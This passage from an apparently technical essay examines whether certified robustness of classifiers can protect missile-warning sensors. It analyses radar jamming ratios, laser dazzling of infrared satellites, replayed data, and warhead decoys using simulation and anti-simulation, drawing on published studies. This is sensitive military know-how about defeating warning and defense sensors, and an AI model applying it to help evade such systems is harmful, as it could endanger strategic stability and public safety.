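Let *x* be the data a sensor records when there is no launch, and *x* + *s* the data it records when the same scene also contains a missile. The signal *s* is whatever the missile adds, such as a radar echo. A useful classifier labels *x* "no launch" and *x* + *s* "launch". Call the two certified radii *r*₀ and *r*₁, and write ‖*s*‖ for the norm of *s*, which is the distance between the two inputs. As with the faint plume, the two certified balls cannot overlap, so

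*r*₀ + *r*₁ ≤ ‖*s*‖.

This holds for any network, training method and norm. If the two radii are equal, neither can exceed half of ‖*s*‖. For a radar receiver, energy is proportional to the square of the L2 norm, so a perturbation with half the norm of the echo has a quarter of its energy.

The jamming-to-signal ratio is the received jamming power divided by the received echo power. Engineers usually give it in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 20 dB is a factor of 100. A ratio of one quarter is −6 dB, so no classifier can certify both labels against jamming above −6 dB.

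A designer can protect one label at the expense of the other. If *r*₁ is 90 percent of ‖*s*‖, the "launch" label is safe up to −0.9 dB, but the "no launch" label is safe only up to −20 dB. At 0 dB, neither label can be certified, because the jammer has as much energy as the echo. In the worst case, it could transmit an exact copy of *s* to fake a missile's echo, or the exact negative of *s* to cancel a real one.

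Somewhere between *x* and *x* + *s* the label must change, and the certified radius there is zero. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves a general version of this and concludes that the robustness of a non-trivial classifier cannot be certified. This conclusion holds for a guarantee that covers every possible input, but a certificate for one input well away from the boundary is still valid.

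Real data contain many pairs of similar inputs with different labels, so the limit also affects accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives an upper bound on certified accuracy for four datasets. The bound falls steadily as the required radius grows, and faster for CIFAR-10 than for a set of clothing images.

### The power of a jammer

A radar receiver samples a voltage, and power is proportional to voltage squared, so the sum of the squared samples, which is the square of their L2 norm, measures the energy received. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) chose the L2 norm for this reason in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, which studies classifiers that recognize people and their movements from changes in Wi-Fi signals. They set the attacker's limit in decibels and converted it to a norm. For example, a perturbation 20 dB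 weaker than the signal has 10 percent of the signal's norm.

An analyst can therefore calculate the norm of a radar perturbation from the jammer's power and distance.

An L2 limit can be converted to a jamming-to-signal ratio only if the classifier receives the signal on its original scale. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on simulated radar images of cones, cylinders and other shapes. They argued that an attack on a radar should alter the received signal rather than the pixels of the finished image, but they measured robustness on the image. The smallest successful change averaged about 2 percent of the image's L2 norm. The images use a logarithmic scale, so multiplying a pixel's amplitude by ten always adds 0.4 to its value, even though this takes far more energy for a bright pixel than for a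 dim one. The 2 percent therefore doesn't correspond to any particular jamming-to-signal ratio.

An example with invented, round numbers shows how strong jamming can be. A radar transmits 1 megawatt through an antenna with a gain of 10,000, so its beam is 10,000 times as intense as it would be if the antenna radiated equally in all directions. The target is 1,000 km away and has a radar cross-section of 1 square meter.

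The beam's intensity at the target is about 0.8 milliwatts per square meter. The target intercepts and scatters about 0.8 milliwatts, so to the radar it is equivalent to a 0.8-milliwatt transmitter. A "self-screening" jammer travels on the target or close beside it. If its effective power toward the radar is 10 watts, all within the radar's frequency band, its signal is about 12,600 times (41 dB) stronger than the echo. Both signals travel the same path to the same antenna, so the ratio is the same when they arrive.

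The textbook formula is

*J*/*S* = 4π*R*²*P*_J / (*P*_T*GA*),

where *R* is the distance, *P*_J the jammer's effective power, *P*_T the radar's power, *G* the antenna gain and *A* the target's cross-section. The distance is squared because the radar's beam must first travel to the target, while the jammer starts there. As the target approaches, the echo therefore gains on the jamming:

| Distance | Jamming-to-signal ratio |
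|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 41 dB |
| 100 km | 21 dB |
| 10 km | 1 dB |
| 4.5 km | −6 dB |

Without signal processing, certificates for both labels become possible only when the missile is about 4.5 km from the radar, far too late for a warning. Certificates at 1,000 km would require the jammer to transmit less than 0.2 milliwatts, about a thousandth of the maximum power of a typical mobile phone. To overcome the 10-watt jammer at that distance, the radar would have to transmit about 50 gigawatts.

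These figures assume the best position for the jammer. If the jammer is well outside the radar's main beam, its signal may be thousands of times weaker at the receiver. Radars with many antennas can also cancel signals from a chosen direction, but this does not help against a self-screening jammer, because it would cancel the target's echo too.

### Noise, copied pulses and secret waveforms

A radar can recover an echo much weaker than the noise around it by transmitting a long coded pulse and comparing the received signal with that code. The parts of the echo add up in step, while the noise mostly cancels. If a pulse has 1,000 independent samples, the comparison improves the ratio of echo to noise by a factor of about 1,000, or 30 dB. Combining 100 such pulses can add another 20 dB.

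Against a jammer that transmits random noise, this "processing gain" of 50 dB would reduce the ratio in the example from 41 dB to −9 dB. That is below the limit, so an almost ideal classifier could in principle certify both labels. But the gain applies only at the distance where the echo appears, because the processing spreads the noise over all the distances the radar is watching rather than removing it. An L2 certificate for the whole input counts the noise energy at every distance the classifier receives. If it receives 1,000 distances at once, the total is 1,000 times the noise energy at the target's distance, which cancels 30 dB of the gain. To limit this loss, the designer would have to give the classifier only the data close to a suspected target.

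Processing gain helps much less against a coherent repeater, a jammer that records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy. The copy matches the code, so the radar amplifies it just as it amplifies the echo. If the copy is perfect, the ratio of jamming to echo stays at 41 dB after processing. Errors in the copy reduce the ratio somewhat, but they would have to reduce it by 47 dB to bring it under the limit.

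A radar can hinder a repeater jammer by choosing a new random code for each pulse. The jammer then cannot prepare a copy, or an exact negative, before the pulse arrives. If it transmits a guess, only about a thousandth of the energy matches a code of 1,000 samples, so the guess is no better than noise. But once the pulse reaches the missile, the jammer has the code and can start repeating it almost immediately. A copy delayed by one microsecond appears 150 meters behind the missile. Random codes therefore prevent false echoes in front of the missile, but not behind it.

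An L2 certificate does not account for this advantage, because it covers the worst perturbation of a given energy, whether or not a jammer could produce it. In practice, an attack is considerably weaker when the attacker lacks information. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) limited a simulated attacker's transmit power and varied what it knew. The attacks depended heavily on knowing the channel, which is how the path to the receiver changes a radio signal. An attack designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel.

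Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tested attacks with physical constraints, such as smooth changes over time and across neighboring frequencies. The attacks' average success rate against activity recognition fell from 53.5 to 27.1 percent on laboratory data and from 75.4 to 19.3 percent on data from homes and offices. They applied these constraints to the digital data and transmitted nothing, so the results only approximate a real attack. The constraints would do little to stop a repeater, because a copied echo already has the structure of a real one.

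### Certificates tested on radio classifiers

Researchers have tried randomized smoothing on several radio tasks, including the common task of modulation recognition, or identifying how a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. Kim and colleagues attacked a modulation classifier, then had it label 20 noisy copies of each altered signal and took a vote. In one example, 14 copies received the correct label and six received the attacker's label. This was too close for 95 percent confidence, so the classifier abstained. In another, all 20 labels were correct and the classifier accepted the result. A label that passes this test would probably win a larger vote, but the test does not provide a radius. At 95 percent confidence, even a unanimous vote of 20 would support a radius of only about 1.1σ.

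Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, calculated radii with 10,000 copies and interpreted the L2 radius as the attacker's energy budget. They found that genuine signals had most of their energy at low frequencies, while standard attacks spread theirs more widely. Removing the high frequencies and adding noise raised accuracy under two standard attacks by an average of 18 to 19 percent. An attacker who knew about the filter could put all the attack's energy into the frequencies that pass through.

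How strong a jammer these certificates would cover is unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe their noise level of 0.001 as both σ and the variance, σ². No certified radius could exceed about 0.003 if 0.001 is σ, or about 0.1 if it is the variance. They also do not state the scale of the input signals, which is needed to convert a radius to decibels.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report both certified accuracy and accuracy against a strong attack with a tenth of the signal's energy. These are averages over five types of network:

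| Task | Data | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an activity | Laboratory | 82.1% | 28.6% |
| Recognizing an activity | Homes and offices | 39.1% | 22.5% |
| Identifying a person | Laboratory | 82.5% | 97.8% |
| Identifying a person | Homes and offices | 86.1% | 99.8% |

In the first row, the classifiers gave correct, certified labels to most inputs but failed on most of them under attack. The attack was larger than the certified radius, so these failures do not contradict the certificates. The mean radius was 0.59, but the paper does not give its units. If it applies to the normalized inputs, which have 85,500 values each, it is about 0.2 percent of a typical input's norm, or −54 dB, compared with −10 dB for the attack. The results for identifying people were much better, partly because the attacker had to produce a particular wrong identity, which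 is harder than producing any wrong label.

Adding noise may also be a poor way to test radar images. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Mahalanobis and Tandon (2026) point out that noise often destroys the structure that identifies a target. They instead generate plausible views of the target from other radar positions and combine the classifier's predictions for them. They report better accuracy with and without an attack. But Cohen and colleagues' radius formula depends on normally distributed noise, so it does not apply to a vote over generated views.

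Wang and Sahay (2025), in *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*, check a neural network against a classical statistical test. Their simulated receiver uses eight antennas to detect whether a signal is present and estimate its direction. The network gives a fast answer, which the slower test then confirms or replaces. The test uses the covariance, which describes how the signals at the antennas vary together, and Wang and Sahay prove a limit on how much a small perturbation can change it. In their simulations, the test stayed accurate under attacks that made the network fail.

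Wang and Sahay's result is encouraging for weak, carefully designed interference, but it does not certify the final decision, because the proof limits the change in the covariance without showing that the change is too small to alter that decision. The limit is also useful only when the perturbation's energy is small compared with the signal's. Wang and Sahay exclude an attacker who changes the signals so much that the test's statistical assumptions fail, which a jammer at 41 dB could easily do.

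Kim and colleagues define the attacker's limit as a maximum transmit power, while the other researchers mostly use a ratio of signal to perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) wrote that radio research had no definition of an "imperceptible" perturbation. For communications, they proposed any change that an ordinary receiver can filter out without making many more errors. For radar, they suggested an equivalent definition, under which a perturbation is small if it barely changes the receiver operating characteristic, the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. That definition makes sense for subtle attacks, but it excludes ordinary jamming, which is meant to make detection worse.

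A limit on transmit power would be more useful for missile warning. A certificate could then guarantee that no jammer below a certain power and beyond a certain distance would change the label, and intelligence analysts could judge whether an adversary has a stronger one. The main difficulty is that, in the example above, the certified power against a repeater at 1,000 km would be below 0.2 milliwatts. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists certification during operation as an open problem even for civilian radio systems.

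### Dazzling an infrared sensor

Suppose a laser raises 10,000 pixels of an infrared image by 0.9 each, on a scale where 1 is the brightest value the sensor can record. The L2 norm of this perturbation is 0.9 × √10,000, or 90. The certified radius from a 99 percent vote at σ = 0.5 was 1.16. The perturbation is about 78 times that radius, so the certificate does not cover it.

An L-infinity certificate doesn't cover the laser either. Researchers often use a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, and the laser changes each pixel by 0.9. A patch certificate, which allows any change within one small region, might cover a small laser spot but not a frame that is mostly white.

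The L2 norm also has less physical meaning for a camera than for a radar. A pixel's value is already roughly proportional to the light energy it collected, so the sum of the changes in pixel values measures the added light better than the sum of their squares. A given amount of light has a much larger L2 norm if it falls on one pixel than if it spreads over 10,000. Unlike a limit on jammer power, a limit on laser power therefore does not translate into a single L2 radius.

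Saturation is a more basic problem. Each pixel can hold only a certain amount of charge, and when it is full, extra light does not change the reading. Suppose a pixel's maximum reading is 1.0, the background is 0.1, and a missile's plume adds 0.2. Without a laser, the sensor records 0.1 without the plume and 0.3 with it. A laser that adds 1.5 raises these totals to 1.6 and 1.8, but the sensor records 1.0 in both cases.

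If this happens in every pixel where the plume would appear, the data are the same with and without a launch, and the norm of *s* is zero. A classifier must give both cases the same label, so it will be wrong in one of them. No training or certification can restore the difference. A certificate for the saturated image may still have a large radius, since many nearly white images probably get the same label.

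Dazzling can also hide a plume without saturating the detector. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root. At 10,000 photons, the variation is about 100, so a plume that adds 500 is easy to detect. If a laser raises the total to a million, the variation is about 1,000 and hides the plume. Software can subtract the laser's average brightness but not this random variation.

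Lasers are effective because their beams are narrow, whereas a rocket's exhaust sends light in every direction. A beam that spreads by one ten-thousandth of a radian is 3.6 km wide when it reaches geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, and covers less than a billionth of the sky. Within that beam, a 1-watt laser is as bright as a source of about 1.6 gigawatts that shines equally in all directions. A satellite at 1,000 km would receive roughly 1,300 times as much light from both the laser and the plume, so moving satellites closer to Earth does not change the ratio between the two.

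A laser must also have a wavelength that the sensor's filters let through. Public descriptions of SBIRS list short-wave and mid-wave infrared bands, and a band in which the sensor can see to the ground. Rocket exhaust is especially bright near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers, but water vapor and carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere absorb strongly there, so a ground laser at these wavelengths would lose most of its light before it reached space. In the band that sees to the ground, the sensor can detect a missile earlier, but light from a ground laser can also reach it more easily. The detectors' saturation levels, their exact filters and any protective shutters are not public, so outsiders can't calculate how powerful a laser would have to be.

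Severe dazzling is easy to detect. A program can count saturated pixels without any machine learning and report that part of the view is missing. This does not reveal a launch hidden by the dazzling, but it is more useful than a certified "no launch" label for a white image.

### When a certificate guarantees a missed launch

Larger certified radii can make faint launches impossible to detect. Suppose a classifier labels an empty frame "no launch" with a certified radius of 1.16, and a distant missile then brightens a single pixel by 0.9. The new frame is 0.9 away from the empty one, which puts it inside the certified ball, so the certificate guarantees that the classifier misses the missile. The classifier would also miss a plume that brightened four pixels by 0.5 each, because that change has a norm of 1.0.

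For randomized smoothing, the reason is that a radius of 1.16 requires a lot of noise. With σ = 0.5, the brightest noise value among 10,000 pixels is typically about 1.9, so a plume of 0.9 is lost in the noise.

Using a sequence of frames helps the sensor detect a plume. If the same plume appears in 100 frames, its total norm is ten times as large, or 9.0, which exceeds the radius of 1.16, so a miss is no longer guaranteed. But the norm of a laser that dazzles all 100 frames also grows tenfold, to 900, so the sensor gains no advantage over a continuous attack.

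Machine-learning researchers call this problem excessive invariance, meaning that a classifier ignores changes that should alter its answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) examined it before researchers applied the idea to robustness training. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe an extreme case, a classifier that always returns the same label, like the program that labeled every track "false".

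Their more realistic example is a classifier that first turns each pixel of a handwritten digit black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This removes most small perturbations, but it also turns a "1" with the faint extra strokes of a "4" into an ordinary "1". A missile-warning program that did the same would erase every plume whose pixels stayed below half brightness.

A classifier may have this problem despite high test accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier to tell which of two spheres of different sizes a point lay on, and made it ignore ten of each point's 500 coordinates. It was almost 100 percent accurate on ordinary test data, yet an attacker could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, without changing the classifier's label. Similarly, a warning classifier could do well on years of operational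 logs and still ignore a kind of faint launch that rarely appears in them.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 percent on MNIST digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, about 13 times the usual 8/255. They changed digits within this limit to look like different digits, and asked 40 people to label them.

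On 100 images altered by a program, the classifier returned the original label 96 percent of the time, about as often as certified. But it matched the human labels on only 63 percent, because many of the images now showed a different digit. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it matched the human labels only 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but the perturbation set included changes that should have altered the label.

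Robust classifiers without certificates had the same weakness. When digits were altered enough that people read them as different digits, an undefended network agreed with the people 51 percent of the time, while five robust networks agreed 8 to 27 percent of the time. Training with rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it. For missile warning, the equivalent would be to add simulated faint launches to the training data.

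Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in any image collection with small objects, since a small L2 change can cover the whole object. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches the true labels is as hard as solving the classification problem. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends ordinary norms partly on similar grounds, arguing that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general, whereas a small Lp ball is precise enough for a proof. It also accepts that a classifier should be free to change its label when a perturbation changes what the input means.

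This defense is stronger for warning sensors than for photographs, because engineers can calculate the faintest signal a missile should produce. They can then keep the "no launch" radius below the norm of that signal. For the one-pixel plume of 0.9, equal protection for both labels would allow a radius of at most 0.45 for each. The strategic and theater warning crews might want to divide the 0.9 differently, since a larger "launch" radius leaves less protection against false alarms. Neither division would protect against the laser's perturbation of 90.

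## Decoys and replayed signals that match a real launch

A pixel saturated by a laser gives the same reading with or without a plume. An adversary can also make the two cases indistinguishable without overloading the sensor, by supplying the data that a real launch would have produced. The adversary can place a decoy in the sensor's field of view or replay recorded signals into the data stream after the sensor.

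### One input with two causes

Suppose a missile launch produces the data *x*, and on another day a decoy produces the same *x*. As with the saturated image, the classifier has to give the same label both times, so it either raises a false alarm for the decoy or misses the missile. A certified radius of 100 around *x* would be equally valid on both days, because the proof concerns the numbers in *x* and not the event that produced them.

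Randomizing the classifier's output does not help either. If a classifier labels *x* "launch" with probability *q*, it raises a false alarm with probability *q* when a decoy produced *x*, and it misses the missile with probability 1 − *q* when a missile produced *x*. The two error rates add up to 1 for any *q*. This also applies to randomized smoothing, which adds the same kind of noise to *x* whichever object produced it.

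The decision can then depend only on how likely each cause is and how bad each error would be. If 99 of every 100 events that produce *x* are decoys, "no launch" is usually the right answer, but that figure has to come from a source other than *x*, such as intelligence about the adversary or a different type of sensor that the decoy does not fool.

### The distances in a replay

Suppose an intruder recorded 100 infrared frames of a real launch last year and feeds them to the ground software today, when there is no launch. The distance between these frames and data from a real launch is zero, so any program that checks whether the data look like a launch will find a perfect match.

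However, the perturbation is large because today's undisturbed scene contains no launch. If the recorded plume has a total L2 norm of 9, as in the earlier example of a plume in 100 frames, and the recorded clouds differ from today's by 0.02 in each of a million pixel readings, the cloud differences have a norm of 20. The combined norm is about 22, or 19 times the certified radius of 1.16 from the earlier examples.

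A certificate concerns only how far the received data are from a change of label, so it measures neither of these distances. In this replay, it proves that slightly different recordings of last year's launch would also have been labeled "launch", which is irrelevant. It would protect today's label only if today's undisturbed data lay within 1.16 of the recording.

As with the faint plume, a certificate large enough to cover the replay would force the classifier to give an empty scene and a genuine launch the same label. An intruder can also hide a launch by replaying a quiet scene, and the "no launch" label may then have a large, valid certificate.

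Even data that did not come from a real launch can set off an alarm, as a training tape did at NORAD in 1979. Detecting a replay depends on evidence of when and where the data originated, which an image of a plume does not contain.

### When the match is only close

Most decoys will be imperfect. But if an attacker can change any input by up to ε (epsilon), and the data from a launch and a false event are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can make them identical by moving both to the midpoint. This is the two-signal limit again, from the attacker's side. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, extended the argument from a single pair to whole populations.

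The method pairs each launch with a different false event, choosing the pairs so that as many as possible lie within 2ε of each other. Any classifier must fail on at least one member of each close pair. Let *D* be the share of pairs that are still too far apart to confuse. If launches and false events are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under attack is

½(1 − *D*).

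Optimal transport studies how to pair the points of one distribution with those of another so that the average penalty is as small as possible. Here, the penalty is 0 if the two points in a pair lie within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise, and *D* is the smallest possible average penalty.

For example, suppose the only measurement is brightness. Four false events have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four launches have values of 3.5, 5, 7 and 9.

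| Attacker's budget | Close pairs | *D* | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 37.5% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 50% |

With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can make the launch at 3.5 indistinguishable from the false event at 3, and the launch at 5 indistinguishable from the false event at 4. With a budget of 2.5, the attacker can pair every launch with a false event in this way, and no classifier can do better than random guessing. Pydi and Jog prove that classifiers are limited to random guessing exactly when the attacker can pair the two populations completely.

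The formula also implies that the miss rate and the false alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − *D*, no matter how rare launches are. In the example, where the attacker has a budget of 0.5, the operators can trade one kind of error for the other but cannot bring the sum of the two rates below 50 percent.

Sensor noise makes the problem worse. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error rate when normally distributed noise affects both classes equally. If the class averages are six standard deviations apart, the best classifier is wrong 0.13 percent of the time without an attack. If an attacker can shift each signal by up to one standard deviation, the error rate rises to 2.3 percent. It rises to 16 percent for shifts of up to two standard deviations and 50 percent for three.

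Real classifiers fail at smaller perturbations than these limits require. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 categories and found that the standard method of robust training stopped working at an L2 budget of about 1.5, much smaller than the budget needed to make the two categories indistinguishable. For missile warning, calculating *D* would require representative data on launches and false events, including decoys that an adversary may not yet have revealed.

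### The security margin between two sources

Two sources are usually easier to tell apart the longer they are observed. Barni and Tondi worked out when an attacker can prevent this in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014). In their model, a defender receives a long sequence of readings and must decide which of two sources produced it. The attacker alters one source's readings to imitate the other's, but the average change per reading is limited.

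They define the security margin as the largest average change at which the defender can still distinguish the sources reliably, meaning that both kinds of error become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. They prove that this margin equals the "earth mover distance", the smallest average change that turns one source's distribution of readings into the other's. The name comes from treating the distributions as two piles of earth and measuring the work needed to reshape one into the other.

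Suppose a sensor marks each reading as bright or dim. A missile's readings are bright 70 percent of the time and a decoy's 40 percent, so the security margin is 0.3. An attacker who changes 20 percent of the decoy's readings from dim to bright raises its bright share only to 60 percent, and a long enough sequence will reveal the difference. If the attacker changes 30 percent, the proportions match and no sequence is long enough to tell the two apart. Random interference is much less effective because it also turns bright readings dim. Flipping a random 30 percent of the decoy's readings would raise its bright share only to 46 percent.

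For normally distributed brightness values, the margin is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If a missile's readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a decoy's average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 9 + 1 = 10. This is an average squared change, equivalent to changing a typical reading by about 3.2, the square root of 10.

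Barni and Tondi assume that successive readings are independent and that the defender considers only how often each value occurs. A rocket's brightness changes in a characteristic order as it climbs and drops its stages, so a defender who also checks the order could catch a decoy that produces each value in the right proportion. However, their theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length, and a missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

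### Imitating a launch

A decoy has to look like a rising rocket to deceive an infrared warning satellite. The Aerospace Corporation's *Spoofing* (2023), an entry in a catalog of attacks on space systems, describes decoys and emitters that imitate a missile's heat signature, radar signature and stage separation. Their purpose is to distract the defenders, or make them waste interceptors, before a real strike. According to the entry, warning software would process the false scene as a real event until later analysis corrected the mistake. The entry gives no figures for the thrust, heat or cost of such a decoy.

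A fire on the ground may be as bright as a missile's plume, but it does not climb or accelerate. To match the motion too, a decoy would have to be something like a rocket. A real missile without a warhead would produce data identical to those from an armed one, because the satellite detects the exhaust and not the payload. The label "launch" would be correct, and its certificate might be valid too, but someone could still wrongly conclude that the launch was a nuclear attack. A country that faked such an attack would risk a real nuclear response, which is a strong reason not to try it.

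### Hiding a warhead among decoys

Midcourse decoys make it hard for radars to count the warheads and for interceptors to find them. They do not create a false attack, because they travel on a missile that the satellites have probably already detected. The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop and lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States.

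During this phase, gravity accelerates all the objects equally and there is almost no air to slow the light ones, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study of the American missile defense planned at the time, explains how an attacker could exploit this.

In a tactic called simulation, the attacker builds decoys that look like the warhead. The defender may still find a small difference that identifies the warhead. The attacker can respond by making every object slightly different, so that the warhead is no longer the only one that differs from the rest.

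In anti-simulation, the attacker disguises the warhead to look like a decoy. For example, the attacker may put it inside a metal-coated balloon and release many empty balloons with it. Radar waves do not pass through the metal, so the radar cannot tell which balloon holds the warhead. If the balloons also match in temperature and motion, infrared sensors receive identical inputs from them and cannot tell them apart either.

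Sessler and colleagues point out that missile-defense software could discard a warhead disguised by anti-simulation, because a common way to save time is to quickly discard objects that look nothing like a warhead. False Track Reduction carries a similar risk if it hides doubtful tracks from operators.

Anti-simulation also explains the factor of two in the optimal-transport results. Suppose a bare warhead and an ordinary decoy differ by 10 units in the sensor data. With simulation alone, the attacker must change the decoy by 10, but an attacker who can alter both objects needs to change each by only 5. A defender will therefore underestimate the threat if they consider how well an adversary can build imitation warheads but assume that the warhead itself will look as expected.

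If the sensors cannot tell warheads from decoys, the defense must shoot at every object. Sessler and colleagues consider ten missiles that release two nuclear warheads and 500 decoys against a defense with 250 interceptors. Even if every interceptor hits its target, the defense has slightly less than a 50 percent chance of destroying each warhead and less than a 25 percent chance of destroying both.

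### Can sensors still separate them?

Sessler and colleagues concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the planned system. One objection is that this conclusion puts no limit on the attacker's skill. A decoy that works on paper may inflate badly or have the wrong wobble or temperature, and a country with few flight tests may not find out. The American Physical Society accepts that imitation warheads might need flight tests, but argues that an attacker could use ground facilities to secretly test balloons that enclose a warhead.

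Supporters of missile defense also argue that a decoy must match the warhead in several ways at once. A warhead is heavy and holds its heat, and its mass affects how it spins and wobbles. Radar responds mainly to an object's shape and surface, while infrared sensors respond to its temperature. In 2012, the National Academies recommended that the United States combine long observations by high-frequency X-band radars with infrared and visible-light measurements.

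Combining sensors can increase the distance between a warhead's measurements and a decoy's. Suppose the two objects differ by 1 unit in radar data, 2 in temperature and 2 in wobble, where each unit is the typical error of that measurement. The combined L2 distance is √(1 + 4 + 4), or 3, which is larger than any single difference. But a measurement that is the same for both objects adds nothing. Anti-simulation makes the calculation harder because the defender no longer knows what the disguised warhead should look like.

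Mass is the hardest property to fake cheaply, but differences in mass become clear only when the objects enter the atmosphere. Air resistance slows an object in proportion to its drag coefficient times its area, divided by its mass. A decoy with the same shape and size as a warhead but one hundredth of its mass therefore slows 100 times as quickly at the same speed and altitude. This slowing begins at an altitude of about 100 km, less than a minute before impact, which is too late for interceptors that work only in space and for anyone who had to judge the attack 20 minutes earlier.

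Flight tests have not settled whether interceptors can distinguish realistic decoys from their target. By the American Physical Society's count, 11 of 20 intercept tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which protects the continental United States, succeeded between 1999 and 2024. When a test included decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use this difference to tell them apart. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) likewise found no realistic decoys in the tests it covered.

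The Pentagon's testing office is more favorable, concluding that the system had shown it could defend the country against a few missiles with "simple countermeasures" when using all its planned sensors. The Missile Defense Agency rejected the conclusion in the first edition of the American Physical Society's study that no American system had proved effective against realistic intercontinental missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

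The testing office's conclusion and the American Physical Society's criticism can both be right, because they differ mainly over which decoys an adversary would use. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) judge in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures, but the paper is about space-based interceptors, to which different countermeasures apply. The critical studies are not fully independent of one another. The Union of Concerned Scientists helped organize the 2000 study, and Steve Fetter worked on both that study and the American Physical Society's.

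The public evidence supports the critics on what the United States has demonstrated, but it is weaker on what an adversary's decoys can do because their quality is secret. The argument for combining several wavelengths is physically sound, but it depends on sensors that the United States has not fully deployed. The American Physical Society found that the system lacked continuous X-band coverage and that the new radar in Alaska, which uses a longer wavelength than X-band, measures distance and angle less finely.

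### What a certificate for decoys would need

A perturbation set defined by the decoy's physical properties would be more useful than a ball around the sensor data, which poorly describes what a decoy builder can do. Let θ (theta) stand for those properties, such as thrust, heat output and mass, and let *g*(θ) be the sensor data the decoy would produce. The certificate would then prove that *f*(*g*(θ)) = "no launch" for every θ within stated limits.

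This would be possible only if no decoy within those limits could produce the same data as a real launch. For example, suppose a sensor's reading is proportional to a rocket's thrust. Every missile of concern gives a reading of at least 100, and intelligence analysts are confident that no decoy exceeds 30. A classifier that labels readings above 65 as launches then separates the two, with a margin of 35 units on each side for sensor errors or mild jamming.

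Even if the proof is correct, the limit of 30 could be wrong, because it relies on an assumed relation between thrust and the sensor's reading. Another fuel might emit twice as much infrared light for the same thrust, raising the reading to 60 and leaving a margin of only 5. Four decoys flying close together might fall within one pixel and give a combined reading of 120. In both cases the assumed relation would be false, even though every decoy stayed within the thrust limit.

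The limits on a missile are firmer than those on a decoy because physics imposes them. A rocket's starting mass divided by its final mass must be at least *e*^(*v*/*u*), where *v* is the speed it gains and *u* is its exhaust speed. Intercontinental warheads travel at more than 7 km per second. With an exhaust speed of 3 km per second, the ratio is about 10, so a missile carrying a 500-kilogram warhead must weigh at least 5.2 tonnes at launch. It needs more than 51 kilonewtons of thrust to lift off. Real missiles need considerably more, since this calculation leaves out their tanks and engines and the speed they lose to gravity and air resistance.

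No similar law limits the thrust of a decoy. Its builder can choose a larger engine, so any upper limit has to rest on what the adversary is able or willing to spend. Given a reliable estimate of how dim a missile's exhaust could be, a designer could therefore certify that the system will detect every missile above the minimum thrust, but a guarantee against false alarms from decoys would be less secure.

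Each missile can lift only so much, which limits the total weight of its decoys. Sessler and colleagues cite an estimate of a few kilograms per decoy. If 400 kilograms are available and each decoy weighs 4, the missile can carry 100. This helps the defender estimate how many objects to expect, but the mass limit alone doesn't help the classifier tell decoys from warheads in midcourse, because a 4-kilogram decoy follows the same path as a warhead until they reach the atmosphere.

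The function *g* also needs testing against real decoys, but the lack of realistic tests leaves little data. According to the American Physical Society, the Missile Defense Agency developed its own models of enemy threats, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office still considered the simulations inadequate for measuring the system's effectiveness. These judgments concern interception, but a certificate for midcourse decoys would depend on the same kind of model.

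A limit on cost is the easiest limit to state and perhaps also to get wrong. A country that is retiring old intercontinental missiles already owns them, and launching one without a warhead as a decoy may cost it very little. An analyst who reasonably assumes that nobody would buy such a missile just to deceive a satellite might exclude this decoy by mistake.

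## Laboratory attacks on sensors and certificates built to cover them

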